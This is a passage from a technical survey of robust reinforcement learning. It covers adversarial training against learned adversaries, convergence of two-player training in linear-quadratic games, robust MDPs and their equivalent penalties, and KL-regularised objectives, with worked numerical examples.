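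Work on smoothness penalties has focused on making them effective. In *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing*, Kobayashi and Yamanaka (2026) attribute the weak performance of an earlier smoothness penalty to a mismatch between its theory and implementation. They identify three causes and correct them. Their evidence is experimental and includes a four-legged robot that moves smoothly and copes with sudden changes in its target speed. Andam and colleagues (2026) bound the robustness gap but not the sub-optimality gap.

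A penalty that lacks these theorems can still give good returns. In Jarne Ornia and colleagues' experiments, PPO with the SA-Reg penalty scored 0.94 on LavaGap without disturbance, compared with 0.95 for plain PPO. Both scored 0.91 in the world with moving obstacles. In LavaCrossing, a third grid world, the penalty reduced the score from 0.95 to 0.88.

*On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* tests the same penalty on four simulated robots, with 17 training runs per method. The median agent's undisturbed score rose from 3,081 to 3,518 on Hopper and from 4,662 to 4,875 on Walker2d. It fell from 5,048 to 4,780 on Halfcheetah and from 5,381 to 5,367 on Ant. The Halfcheetah difference is small compared with the standard deviation of 1,456 between episodes. These scores come from weights tuned for each method, so they show what a well-chosen weight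 can achieve, and none of the bounds above would have identified that weight before training.

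## Training against a learned adversary

Adversarial training replaces the penalty with a second learner, which gains whatever the policy loses. The policy then trains on whole runs under attack, including the states that attacks lead to, which a one-step penalty misses. Jarne Ornia and colleagues say that this also removes the convergence guarantees of policy gradient methods. Their claim is nearly right for neural networks, but in linear systems with quadratic costs, some versions of adversarial training provably reach the policy with the best worst-case return.

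### The training loop

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, describe a typical version, alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA). The adversary is a neural network that receives the true state and outputs a change to the observation, which the algorithm clips to the perturbation radius $b$. Each round has two halves:

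1. With the adversary frozen, the policy acts on altered observations, and PPO updates it from the rewards it collects.
2. With the policy frozen, the two run again, and PPO updates the adversary on the same rewards with their signs reversed.

In the experiments, each half is a single PPO update. The adversary treats the policy as part of its environment, so it needs no access to the policy's weights. It also learns to plan over many steps, unlike an attack that only searches for the worst observation at the current step.

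The loop aims at

$$\max_\pi\min_\nu J(\pi,\nu),$$

where $J(\pi,\nu)$ is the expected discounted reward of policy $\pi$ when adversary $\nu$ interferes. The usual target is a Nash equilibrium, a pair in which neither side can do better by changing alone. At such a pair, $\pi$ has the highest worst-case return.

### Forces, actions and observations

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues introduced the method in 2017 as robust adversarial reinforcement learning. Their adversary acts on the environment itself, for example by pushing on a robot's joints. The next state depends on both players' actions, with transition probabilities $P(s'|s,a,\bar a)$, where $\bar a$ is the adversary's action. The training is meant to prepare the policy for errors in the simulator, such as a wrong mass or friction coefficient.

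Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, let the adversary interfere with the policy's actions. In one version the adversary's action replaces the policy's with probability $\alpha$. In the other, the environment executes the weighted average $(1-\alpha)a+\alpha\bar a$. With replacement, the best worst-case value of each state satisfies

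$$V(s)=(1-\alpha)\max_a q(s,a)+\alpha\min_a q(s,a),\qquad q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')].$$

The policy sees the true state, so dynamic programming works as in an ordinary MDP, and in a finite problem one deterministic policy is best in every state. This guarantee fails when an adversary alters the observations, as in the three-state circle example.

ATLA's adversary alters observations, which makes the policy harder to train. A policy facing a fixed adversary that applies forces or changes actions is in an ordinary MDP, but if the fixed adversary alters observations, the problem becomes partially observable and the best policy may need to remember earlier observations. Zhang and colleagues demonstrate this in a small grid world with traps, where an adversary that can shift the observed position by one cell makes the ordinary optimal policy step into a trap repeatedly. A policy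 with eight memory states almost eliminates the effect. However, that policy counters one particular adversary, and a new adversary trained against it might defeat it.

*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) introduces PA-AD, which divides the observation adversary into two parts. A "director" learns which change in the policy's action would do the most damage over the whole run, and an "actor" computes an observation that causes this change. The director searches over actions, which usually have far fewer dimensions than image observations. As a training method, PA-AD keeps ATLA's objective and changes only the search for the adversary.

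### Why two learners may not converge

In ordinary policy gradient the objective stays fixed, and every sufficiently small step along the exact gradient raises it. With two learners, each update changes the objective of the other. A game with one number per player shows the consequence. One player chooses $x$ to minimise $xy$, and the other chooses $y$ to maximise it. The equilibrium is $x=y=0$. If both take gradient steps of size 0.1 at the same time,

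$$x\leftarrow x-0.1\,y,\qquad y\leftarrow y+0.1\,x,$$

then the squared distance from equilibrium changes from $x^2+y^2$ to $1.01\,(x^2+y^2)$. The distance itself grows by a factor of about 1.005 at each step, and after 1,000 steps it is about 145 times larger. Smaller steps slow the growth but do not stop it.

Training the agent and the adversary in turn, as ATLA does, helps only a little. The pair then circles the equilibrium about once every 63 steps, at a distance that varies by roughly 5 per cent but does not shrink over time.

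Neural networks add further problems. Zhang, Yang and Başar (2019) point out in *Policy Optimization Provably Converges to Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Games* that the objective is generally neither convex in one player's parameters nor concave in the other's, and that finding an equilibrium of such a game is computationally intractable in the worst case. An equilibrium may also not exist. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2022) note in *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* that for networks the result generally depends on which player chooses first, and that when it does, no pair of parameters can be an equilibrium.

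### A linear system that adversarial training destabilises

The linear-quadratic case is simple enough to show exactly what goes wrong. Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, study the alternating scheme of Pinto and colleagues on systems whose next state is a linear function of the state, the control $u$ and a disturbance $w$. In their one-dimensional example,

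$$s_{t+1}=2.7\,s_t-0.45\,u_t-0.15\,w_t,\qquad \text{cost}=\sum_t\big(s_t^2+u_t^2-2.0736\,w_t^2\big).$$

The agent minimises the cost and the adversary maximises it. The last term charges the adversary for its disturbances. With $u=-Ks$ and $w=-Ls$, the state is multiplied at each step by $m=2.7+0.45K+0.15L$, and the system is stable if $|m|<1$. Starting from $s_0=1$, a stable pair has cost

$$\frac{1+K^2-2.0736\,L^2}{1-m^2}.$$

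Without a disturbance, any $K$ between −8.22 and −3.78 keeps the system stable. Zhang, Hu and Başar start at $K=-4.6$ and train the adversary first. As $L$ approaches 2.47, $m$ approaches 1. The adversary's penalty is then about 12.6 per unit of squared state, while the agent's cost is 22.2, so the total grows without limit. The adversary's problem therefore has no solution for the agent to train against, and gradient ascent drives the system into instability.

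The remedy is to start with a controller that makes destabilising the system too expensive for the adversary. In this example the smallest destabilising $|L|$ is $(1-|2.7+0.45K|)/0.15$, so the condition is

$$2.0736\left(\frac{1-|2.7+0.45K|}{0.15}\right)^2>1+K^2,$$

which holds for $K$ between about −6.66 and −4.95. Zhang, Hu and Başar call such a controller robustly stabilising. For systems of any dimension they express the condition through the $H_\infty$ norm, the largest factor by which the controlled system amplifies a disturbance after weighting by the costs. It must be below 1.

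Even from a good starting point, training can fail if each player trains for too long against a fixed opponent. At $K=-6.6$, which meets the condition, the adversary converges to $L=-2.56$ and the cost is 54. If the agent then trains against this fixed adversary, it learns to exploit the adversary's inability to respond and moves towards $K=-2.92$, where the system becomes unstable. Along the way, the agent's cost falls below zero and then without limit, because the adversary's penalty is subtracted from that cost and grows with the state.

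The cost is also not a reliable sign of instability, because it can remain finite in an unstable system, as Bu, Ratliff and Mesbahi (2019) show in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient for Sequential Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games*. In the example above, $K=-4.6$ and $L=3.27$ make the cost of every step zero, although the state grows by 12 per cent per step.

### Update schedules that converge

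Zhang, Hu and Başar prove convergence for a nested schedule in which the adversary trains to its best reply after each natural gradient step by the agent. If the first controller is robustly stabilising and the step size is below a stated limit, every later controller is too. The controllers converge to the equilibrium with an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of agent updates. The theorem assumes exact gradients and an exact best reply.

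The $xy$ game shows why the nesting helps. With a penalty on large values of $y$, the objective becomes $xy-0.025y^2$. The adversary's best reply to any $x$ is then $y=20x$, so the agent only has to minimise $10x^2$ and no longer circles around an opponent. An alternative that takes less computation is to use two timescales, with the adversary learning faster than the agent. In the same penalised game, the players still spiral outwards if both take simultaneous steps of 0.1, but they converge if only the agent's step is reduced to 0.01. Without the penalty on $y$, using two timescales does not help.

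Zhang, Hu and Başar also tried schedules that need less computation. Simultaneous updates and single alternating updates usually converged from robustly stabilising controllers, but they did not prove convergence for either. Some schedules with several adversary updates per round failed even from such a start. If the available controller is stable but not robustly so, they first adjust it to reduce its $H_\infty$ norm below 1. This fixed the run that started at $K=-4.6$, although they do not prove that the adjustment always succeeds.

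Two earlier results give global convergence under different conditions. Zhang, Yang and Başar update the adversary in an outer loop and the agent's response in an inner loop. They prove that, under their conditions, every stationary point is the equilibrium, although the objective is neither convex nor concave. Their method requires projecting the adversary's parameters back into a safe set after each step, and it assumes that the adversary's penalty at equilibrium is smaller than the state cost. The example above violates this assumption, since the penalty is $2.0736\times0.88^2=1.62$ per unit of squared state and the state cost is 1. Bu and colleagues remove both the assumption and the projection, and allow either player to be in the outer loop. They prove convergence at a sublinear rate with natural gradient steps and at a quadratic rate with quasi-Newton steps, which also use curvature.

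All of these proofs rely on linear dynamics. Outside that setting, Huang and colleagues treat training as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower replies. This matches deployment, where the designer fixes the policy before the environment tests it. The leader's gradient then includes a term for how the follower's reply will change:

$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta}=\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta}+\Big(\frac{d\psi^*}{d\theta}\Big)^{\top}\frac{\partial J}{\partial\psi}.$$

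Here $\theta$ and $\psi$ are the parameters of the policy and adversary, and $\psi^*(\theta)$ is the adversary's best reply. In a zero-sum game the extra term vanishes once the adversary reaches an unconstrained best reply, because $\partial J/\partial\psi$ is then zero. The term matters while the adversary is still learning, or if the players have different objectives.

Huang and colleagues do give them different objectives. A purely hostile adversary may create tasks that nobody could solve, from which the policy learns nothing. Their adversary maximises

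$$-\beta J(\pi,\psi)+(1-\beta)V^*(\psi),$$

where $V^*(\psi)$ is the highest return any policy could achieve in the environment that $\psi$ creates. A second agent, trained in the same environment, supplies an estimate of it. With $\beta=1$ the adversary is purely hostile. With $\beta=0.5$ it maximises regret, the return that the policy loses compared with the best policy for that environment, and so has no reason to create an impossible task.

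Under regularity conditions, the Stackelberg dynamics are guaranteed to converge only locally, to a point that satisfies the conditions for a local equilibrium. If the adversary always has a unique best reply, the leader's return at a global Stackelberg equilibrium is at least as high as at any Nash equilibrium of the same game. Both returns are measured under attack, and the result does not compare either with $J^*$. The exact update requires second derivatives and the inverse of a large matrix. To keep the matrix invertible, the algorithm adds a multiple of the identity, and as this multiple grows, the update approaches an ordinary policy gradient step.

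### Regularised games and ADV-0

Penalising both players also stops the circling. Adding $0.05x^2$ and subtracting $0.05y^2$ in the $xy$ game makes simultaneous steps of 0.1 converge, with the distance to the equilibrium shrinking by about 0.5 per cent per step. However, the penalties may move the equilibrium. In the game $(x-1)(y-2)$, they move it from $x=1$ and $y=2$ to about $x=1.19$ and $y=1.88$.

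*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) applies a regularised game to self-driving cars. Its method, ADV-0, trains an adversary that controls other traffic near the car. The adversary pays a penalty of weight $\tau$ for departing from a reference model of normal traffic, measured by KL divergence. For a fixed driving policy, its best choice is to draw the trajectory $Y$ of the other vehicle with probability

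$$P^*(Y)\propto P_{\text{ref}}(Y)\,\exp\!\big(-J(\pi,Y)/\tau\big).$$

Suppose normal traffic causes a crash with a return of 0 in 1 per cent of runs, and the car earns 50 in all others. The adversary raises the crash probability to 99.6 per cent with $\tau=5$, but only to 1.6 per cent with $\tau=100$. The car's objective, which includes the adversary's penalty, is 23.0 with $\tau=5$ and 49.4 with $\tau=100$, compared with a mean return of 49.5 in normal traffic. An objective of this form also appears in risk-sensitive learning, where the agent gives extra weight to bad outcomes. *Provably Efficient Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive and Robust Adversarial RL* uses the equivalence between the robust and risk-sensitive objectives to study convergence in the linear-quadratic case.

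The convergence theorem for ADV-0 uses a Bellman equation with this penalty. If the values of the next states change by at most some amount, the right-hand side changes by at most $\gamma$ times that amount. Repeatedly applying the right-hand side therefore converges to a unique solution, which the theorem identifies with the Nash equilibrium. The theorem assumes that the adversary's optimisation and the policy improvement are both exact.

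The algorithm differs from this game. In the proof, the adversary chooses again at every step and is penalised each time, but in training it chooses one whole trajectory from the initial situation. The Bellman equation also lets the adversary respond to an action the car has already chosen, whereas at a Nash equilibrium each player commits to a strategy without seeing the other's action. The value of the game can depend heavily on whether the adversary sees the car's action first. Suppose the car gets a reward of 1 for choosing a different side of the road from the adversary and 0 otherwise. With no penalty on the adversary, the car gets nothing if the adversary sees its choice, but an average of one half if both choose at random.

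ADV-0 also approximates the returns, using the geometry of each candidate trajectory and the car's recent paths to avoid simulating every candidate. In a test with 12,800 full simulations, this estimate ranked pairs of candidates correctly 80 per cent of the time. The car's return was 29.9 under attacks selected using the estimate and 27.6 under attacks selected by full simulation, so the adversary in training is weaker than the best available one. Neither the estimate nor the neural networks satisfy the theorem's assumption of exact optimisation.

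A second theorem concerns return on the road. It gives the lower bound

$$J(\pi,P_{\text{real}})\ge J(\pi,P_\psi)-\frac{\sqrt2\,\gamma V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G_\psi\|G_{\text{ref}})\big]},$$

where $P_{\text{real}}$ and $P_\psi$ are real and adversarial traffic, $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible value, and $G_\psi$ and $G_{\text{ref}}$ are the trained and reference traffic models. With $\gamma=0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the factor in front of the root is about 14,000. The bound is uninformative unless the expected KL divergence is below about 0.00005, which leaves the adversary almost no room to depart from normal traffic. If the adversary does not depart at all, the bound puts real return at or above return under the reference model. That amounts to assuming that real traffic is no harder than the model.

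### Worst-case return and the sub-optimality gap

Suppose training does reach an equilibrium, and let $\pi_R$ be its policy. Then $\pi_R$ has the highest worst-case return, but the definition of equilibrium does not mention nominal return. The two are still connected if the adversary may choose to do nothing, because $J(\pi_R)$ is then at least $J_b(\pi_R)$, which is at least $J_b(\pi^*)$ for the ordinary optimum $\pi^*$. Therefore

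$$J^*-J(\pi_R)\;\le\;J^*-J_b(\pi^*).$$

The right-hand side is the robustness gap of the ordinary optimum. This gap is large in exactly the cases where adversarial training seems most necessary, and the designer cannot set it to a chosen tolerance $\varepsilon$.

The bound can be nearly exact. Suppose a short route returns 10 but crosses a ledge, where a wrong action gives −100 instead. A long route has no dangerous spot. If an adversary replaces the agent's action at the ledge with probability 0.1, the short route's expected return is $0.9\times10-0.1\times100=-1$, and its robustness gap is 11. The equilibrium policy takes the long route whenever that route returns more than −1. If the long route returns 8, the sub-optimality gap is 2, but if it returns −0.9, the gap is 10.9. The adversary has the same strength in both cases, so limiting its strength does not by itself limit the loss of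 nominal return.

For action replacement, the argument behind the corrected SA-Reg bound limits the gap to at most $2r_{\max}\alpha/(1-\gamma)^2$, because an adversary that replaces an action with probability $\alpha$ changes the action probabilities by at most $\alpha$ in total variation distance. This bound is as loose as the corrected SA-Reg bound.

The loss can also be small. In the linear-quadratic example, the best controller without a disturbance is $K=-5.20$, with a cost of 32.2. The equilibrium controller, $K=-5.50$, costs 32.9 without a disturbance, about 2 per cent more, but it reduces the cost under the worst disturbance, after subtracting the disturbance penalty, from 35.5 to 34.0. Lowering the penalty on disturbances makes the adversary stronger. As the penalty falls from 2.07 towards 0.83, below which no controller is robustly stabilising, $K$ approaches −6 and the undisturbed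 cost rises to 37.0, or 15 per cent above the optimum. *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control* (2022) studies this trade-off using one objective that includes both random noise and worst-case disturbances, with ordinary control and $H_\infty$ control as its two extremes.

A regret-maximising adversary can give a more direct bound on a policy's sub-optimality gap, $J^*-J(\pi)$, which is its regret in the undisturbed environment. If the adversary can leave the environment alone, the largest regret it can find is at least this gap. For $\beta=0.5$, an exact adversary and an exact $V^*$ would therefore give an upper bound on the gap of the finished policy. In Huang and colleagues' algorithm, both the adversary and the second agent that estimates $V^*$ are approximate, so the algorithm doesn't give a certified bound.

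### Scores without attack

Zhang and colleagues tested ATLA with and without a recurrent network, which can remember earlier observations. Each table entry gives the score without attack, then the lowest score under any of six kinds of attack.

| Robot | PPO | ATLA | PPO with memory | ATLA with memory | ATLA with memory and a smoothness penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 / 636 | 2,559 / 976 | 3,060 / 784 | 3,487 / 1,224 | 3,291 / 1,772 |
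| Walker2d | 4,472 / 1,086 | 3,138 / 2,213 | 2,785 / 1,259 | 3,920 / 3,219 | 3,842 / 3,239 |
| Ant | 5,687 / −872 | 4,894 / 33 | 5,696 / −513 | 5,612 / 716 | 5,359 / 3,765 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 / −660 | 5,417 / 2,170 | 5,609 / −886 | 5,766 / 2,485 | 6,157 / 4,806 |

Without memory, ATLA reduced the undisturbed score by 14 to 30 per cent on all four robots. With memory, it scored higher than PPO with the same kind of network on three robots and 1.5 per cent lower on Ant. This fits the analysis of the policy's half of the loop, in which a policy without memory cannot solve the problem it is trained on. The comparison depends on the baseline, however, because on HalfCheetah ATLA with memory still scored 19 per cent below PPO without memory.

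These scores describe the agent with median robustness among 21 training runs, whose undisturbed score may not be the median. Zhang and colleagues write that ATLA without memory outperforms the SA-Reg penalty on Hopper and Walker2d, but in their table ATLA scores lower under attack, with 976 against SA-Reg's 1,076 on Hopper and 2,213 against 2,908 on Walker2d. The best results under attack come from combining the learned adversary with a smoothness penalty.

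Training against a weak adversary can reduce nominal return without adding robustness. In the same experiments, an earlier method (Pattanaik et al., 2018) that trains against gradient-based attacks scored 9 to 39 per cent below PPO when neither was attacked. Its lowest score under attack was also below PPO's on Hopper and Walker2d.

In *Targeted Query-based Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues (2020) trained an adversary to change an agent's actions so that a simulated vehicle moved away from its goal and towards another. Adversarial training combined with transfer learning halved the rate of successful attacks. This rate measures resistance to the attack, not how much the training reduced nominal return.

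In the more recent driving results, adversarial training raised nominal return. When tested on recorded traffic that does not react to the car, policies trained with ADV-0 had an average reward of 49.56 and a crash rate of 15.9 per cent, compared with 42.93 and 20.9 per cent for policies trained only on recorded traffic. The averages cover six learning algorithms with five training runs each. Against ADV-0's own adversary, the average rewards were 44.60 and 36.80 respectively. Policies trained only on recorded traffic were evidently well below $J^*$, perhaps because their training data lacked rare dangerous situations. Policies trained against a hand-designed adversary showed no such gain. Their average reward on recorded traffic was 42.75.

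The strength of the adversary also affected these results. When $\tau$ was close to zero, ADV-0 nearly always selected the most damaging candidate. This setting was the closest to the worst-case objective, but the policies did worse than at $\tau=0.1$. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* suggests that this was because an overly aggressive adversary overwhelms the policy early in training. At $\tau=5$, the attacks were too similar to ordinary traffic to expose weaknesses consistently.

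## Robust Markov decision processes and the penalties equivalent to them

A learned adversary may fail to find the most damaging disturbance. A robust MDP avoids this problem by fixing a set of possible models in advance and evaluating each policy by its exact minimum return over that set. For some sets, this minimum equals the ordinary return minus a penalty. The penalised return is then an exact guarantee of worst-case return, but only over the set that matches the penalty.

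### Worst cases state by state

The uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$ contains every pair of transition probabilities $P$ and rewards $r$ that the designer considers possible. It usually surrounds a nominal model $(P_0,r_0)$, such as a simulator or an estimate from data. If $J_{P,r}(\pi)$ is the return of policy $\pi$ in one of these models, its worst-case return is

$$J_{\mathcal U}(\pi)=\min_{(P,r)\in\mathcal U}J_{P,r}(\pi).$$

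The adversary changes the model, not the observation, so the policy always sees the true state. The robust Bellman equation computes worst-case values one state at a time:

$$V(s)=\min_{(P,r)\in\mathcal U}\sum_a\pi(a|s)\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)V(s')\Big].$$

As in the state-adversarial MDP, each application multiplies the distance between any two guesses at $V$ by at most $\gamma$, so repeated application converges to a single solution.

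The solution may still be wrong because the equation takes a new minimum in each state. It can therefore combine one model's behaviour in one state with another model's behaviour elsewhere, and this combination may not belong to $\mathcal U$. This cannot happen if $\mathcal U$ is rectangular, meaning that the adversary's choice in one state never restricts its choice in another ($\mathcal U=\prod_s\mathcal U_s$). The adversary can then choose the worst behaviour in every state at once, so the solution is the true worst-case value. Improving the policy in one state also never lowers the worst-case value of another, so dynamic programming works as it does in an ordinary MDP. Derman and colleagues note that algorithms can solve rectangular problems in polynomial time.

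Some sets are rectangular in a stronger sense, where the adversary chooses independently for each action in each state. A deterministic policy is then optimal. If the adversary's choices for different actions in the same state depend on each other, the optimal policy may have to randomise.

### Why rectangular sets make policies cautious

When the adversary can choose independently in each state, it can often produce models that the designer believes impossible. Suppose a robot can take a route through two corridors, which earns 10 minus 6 for each wet corridor, or a detour that always earns 3. The designer knows that at most one corridor is wet, so the worst case for the corridor route is 4. The smallest rectangular set that contains these models also contains one in which both corridors are wet and the route earns −2. The robust policy for that set therefore takes the detour, even though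 its return of 3 is lower than the 4 that the corridor route earns in its real worst case. If both corridors are dry in the nominal model, the policy also gives up 7 units of nominal return.

Similarly, if each state's estimate from data has its own confidence interval, a rectangular set allows all the estimates to be wrong in the most harmful direction at once, which is far less likely than a single such error.

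Dropping rectangularity avoids this pessimism but can make the problem NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. In the corridor example, the best place for the adversary to use its one wet corridor depends on the whole route, so no state-by-state calculation can find it. *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Derman, Men and colleagues, 2023) mentions a few kinds of coupled set for which the problem remains tractable.

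### Reward uncertainty as a penalty on the policy

The simplest equivalence involves one state with known nominal rewards $r_0(a)$. The adversary may add an error $\delta(a)$ to the reward of each action, as long as $\|\delta\|\le\alpha_r$, where $\|\cdot\|$ is the ordinary Euclidean length. The expected reward of a policy changes by $\sum_a\pi(a)\delta(a)$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this sum is at least $-\alpha_r\|\pi\|$, and the adversary achieves that value with $\delta=-\alpha_r\pi/\|\pi\|$. Hence

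$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\alpha_r}\sum_a\pi(a)\big[r_0(a)+\delta(a)\big]=\sum_a\pi(a)r_0(a)-\alpha_r\|\pi\|.$$

The worst-case reward is exactly the nominal reward minus a penalty on the policy. Derman and colleagues prove the same result for multi-step problems, where the penalty $\alpha_r\|\pi(\cdot|s)\|$ applies in every state.

The length of $\pi(\cdot|s)$ is 1 for a deterministic policy and $1/\sqrt{|A|}$ for one that gives all actions equal probability, so this penalty favours randomness, much as entropy regularisation does. Randomness helps because the adversary has one budget for all the actions in a state and must choose its errors before the policy draws an action. Suppose two actions have nominal rewards of 1 and 0.8, and $\alpha_r=0.5$. Always taking the better action gives a nominal reward of 1 and a worst case of 0.5. The robust policy takes it with probability 0.65, which lowers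 the nominal reward to 0.93 but raises the worst case to 0.56.

The shape of the uncertainty set determines the penalty. If the adversary may change each action's reward independently by up to $\alpha_r$, it lowers every reward by $\alpha_r$. The penalty is then the same for every policy, so the ordinary optimal policy is also optimal for the robust problem.

For the Euclidean set, the argument about the penalised maximum in the earlier section on convergence also limits the loss of nominal return. The penalty in each state lies between $\alpha_r/\sqrt{|A|}$ and $\alpha_r$, so the best robust policy $\pi_R$ satisfies

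$$J^*-J(\pi_R)\;\le\;\frac{\alpha_r}{1-\gamma}\Big(1-\frac{1}{\sqrt{|A|}}\Big).$$

With four actions and $\gamma=0.99$, the bound on the sub-optimality gap is $50\alpha_r$, so a designer who can tolerate a gap of 1 can allow for reward errors of length up to 0.02 in every state. Unlike the robustness penalties on altered observations, this penalty gives both an exact worst-case return and a known limit on the gap for the same weight, though the errors it covers are small.

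Dynamic programming still converges with the penalty. Derman and colleagues point out that policy iteration on the penalised problem converges at the same rate as on an ordinary MDP. They also derive a policy gradient that uses only state visits in the nominal model, so training needs no samples from the adversary's models.

Like entropy regularisation, this penalty looks at one state at a time and does not protect a policy against false observations.

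### Transition uncertainty and the value function

If the transitions are uncertain, the damage from a wrong transition depends on how valuable the states are, so the penalty must include $V$. A set that Wang and Zou used in 2022 shows this clearly. At each step, the next state follows the nominal model with probability $1-q$ and is otherwise the adversary's choice. The adversary always chooses the state with the lowest value, and the robust Bellman equation becomes the ordinary one minus

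$$\gamma q\Big(\sum_a\pi(a|s)\sum_{s'}P_0(s'|s,a)V(s')-\min_{s'}V(s')\Big).$$

The penalty is $\gamma q$ times the difference between the expected next value and the lowest value. Suppose a policy earns 1 per step forever, but the set also allows a move to a state where the policy earns nothing more. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $q=0.01$, the worst-case return is 50.25, about half the nominal return of 100.

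The term $\gamma q\min V$ is the same for every state and action, so it doesn't affect which action is best. For this set, the robust policy is therefore the ordinary optimal policy for a shorter horizon, with a discount factor of $\gamma(1-q)$, here 0.9801 instead of 0.99.

Derman and colleagues treat general sets. Their best-known formula is for a ball of radius $\alpha_P$ around the nominal transition probabilities of each state, where the penalty for reward and transition uncertainty together is

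$$\|\pi(\cdot|s)\|\,\big(\alpha_r+\gamma\,\alpha_P\|V\|\big).$$

The resulting problem is called a twice regularised MDP because the penalty depends on both the policy and the value function. The derivation is the same as for rewards, except that $\gamma V$ now multiplies the adversary's changes.

However, the formula is exact only for a ball that includes impossible models, because the altered numbers need not be probabilities that add up to 1. Take 25 states with one action, equal transition probabilities and a reward of 1 everywhere, with $\gamma=0.99$, $\alpha_r=0$ and $\alpha_P=0.002$. Every genuine model gives a return of 100, because the reward is the same wherever the agent goes. The formula gives 50.25, because the adversary reduces each of the 25 probabilities by 0.0004, and 1 per cent of the total probability disappears at every step. The formula therefore gives a valid lower bound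 on the worst-case return over genuine models, but the bound can be far too low. If the adversary's changes for each action had to sum to zero, $\|V\|$ would become $\|V-\bar V\|$, where $\bar V$ is the average value over states, and the penalty in this example would vanish. That version is exact as long as no altered probability becomes negative.

The convergence theorem also restricts $\alpha_P$. To make the equation a contraction, Derman and colleagues require roughly

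$$\alpha_P<\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma\sqrt{|S|}},$$

which is 0.002 for 25 states and 0.0001 for 10,000 states when $\gamma=0.99$. A further condition ensures that higher values of the next states never lower the value of the current one. It limits $\alpha_P$ to the minimum of $u^{\top}P_0(\cdot|s,\cdot)v$ over non-negative vectors $u$ and $v$ of length 1, and they write that its interpretation "remains unclear". In fact this minimum is just the smallest transition probability from $s$. The entries of a non-negative vector of length 1 sum to at least 1, so the expression is never below the smallest probability, and vectors with a single non-zero entry attain it. In a grid world where the agent can move only to neighbouring cells, most transition probabilities are zero, and the condition allows no transition uncertainty at all.

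The main practical benefit of the penalty is speed. On a 5-by-5 grid, Derman and colleagues evaluated a policy in 0.02 seconds with the penalty and 54.8 seconds with a numerical minimisation at every step. Ordinary evaluation took 0.008 seconds. Finding the best policy took 0.03 seconds with the penalty and 118.6 seconds with numerical minimisation. The difference would be smaller for particular uncertainty sets that have faster minimisation methods.

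The 2023 version of the work adds a model-free learning algorithm and proves that it converges when action values are stored in a table. It also adds a version for neural networks, which has to estimate how the penalty depends on $V$. The convergence proof does not extend to this version.

### KL penalties as hidden adversaries

The equivalence can also be read in the other direction, starting from a common penalty and asking which adversary it represents. Brekelmans and colleagues do this for penalties on the KL divergence between the policy and a fixed reference policy $\pi_0$. With weight $\tau$, the objective loses $\tau D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_0)$ in each state. They show that this is the damage from an adversary that replaces the reward $r$ by $r-\Delta$, subject to

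$$\sum_a\pi_0(a|s)\,e^{\Delta(s,a)/\tau}\le1\quad\text{in every state.}$$

One application of Jensen's inequality proves the guarantee:

$$\sum_a\pi(a|s)\Big[\frac{\Delta(s,a)}{\tau}-\log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_0(a|s)}\Big]\le\log\sum_a\pi_0(a|s)\,e^{\Delta(s,a)/\tau}\le0.$$

The expected reduction in reward is thus at most $\tau D_{\mathrm{KL}}$. The adversary reaches this limit with $\Delta=\tau\log(\pi/\pi_0)$, which lowers the reward of actions that the policy takes more often than the reference does. The constraint depends only on the reference policy and the weight, so maximising the penalised return is the same as solving a robust MDP with a fixed, rectangular set of rewards. By contrast, the set that Derman and colleagues give for the KL penalty changes with the policy.

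With two actions again worth 1 and 0.8, a uniform reference and $\tau=0.2$, the best penalised policy takes the better action with probability 0.73. The adversary lowers that action's reward by 0.076, but must raise the other's by 0.124 to satisfy the constraint. Both are then worth 0.924, which is also the value of the penalised objective. Brekelmans and colleagues prove that the actions the best policy uses always have equal value after the adversary's changes, as in a Nash equilibrium.

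In this example, the adversary can't lower both rewards, because every exponential in the constraint would then exceed 1. A KL penalty therefore protects against errors in the relative value of actions, but not against rewards that are too high for every action.

Entropy regularisation produces the same policies as a KL penalty with a uniform reference, since the two objectives differ by a constant. But the entropy bonus is positive, so the regularised objective is not a lower bound on the actual return, even if the reward is correct. Brekelmans and colleagues use this difference to explain why an earlier analysis seemed to show that maximum-entropy policies are not robust to their own training reward.

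They also mention learning from human preferences as an application. Developers often train a language model to maximise the score of a learned reward model, with a KL penalty for departing from the original language model. If the action is a whole answer and $\Delta$ is the amount by which the reward model overrates it, the inequality gives

$$\text{true reward}\;\ge\;\text{score}-\tau D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_0)-\tau\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{\Delta/\tau}\big],$$

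where the true reward and the score are averages over the trained model's answers. Suppose the reward model overrates one in a thousand of the original model's answers and judges the rest correctly. With $\tau=1$, the last term costs 0.14 if the error is 5 and 3.14 if it is 10. The bound is therefore useful against moderate errors but weakens quickly when rare answers receive very inflated scores. It does not cover altered prompts, which are changes to the observation.

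### Computing the whole frontier

A robust MDP optimises only the worst case. The nominal model counts for no more than any other model in the set, even if it is much more likely to be right. Xu and Mannor, in *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes* (2006), instead maximise a weighted sum of both returns,

$$\omega J(\pi)+(1-\omega)J_{\mathcal U}(\pi),$$

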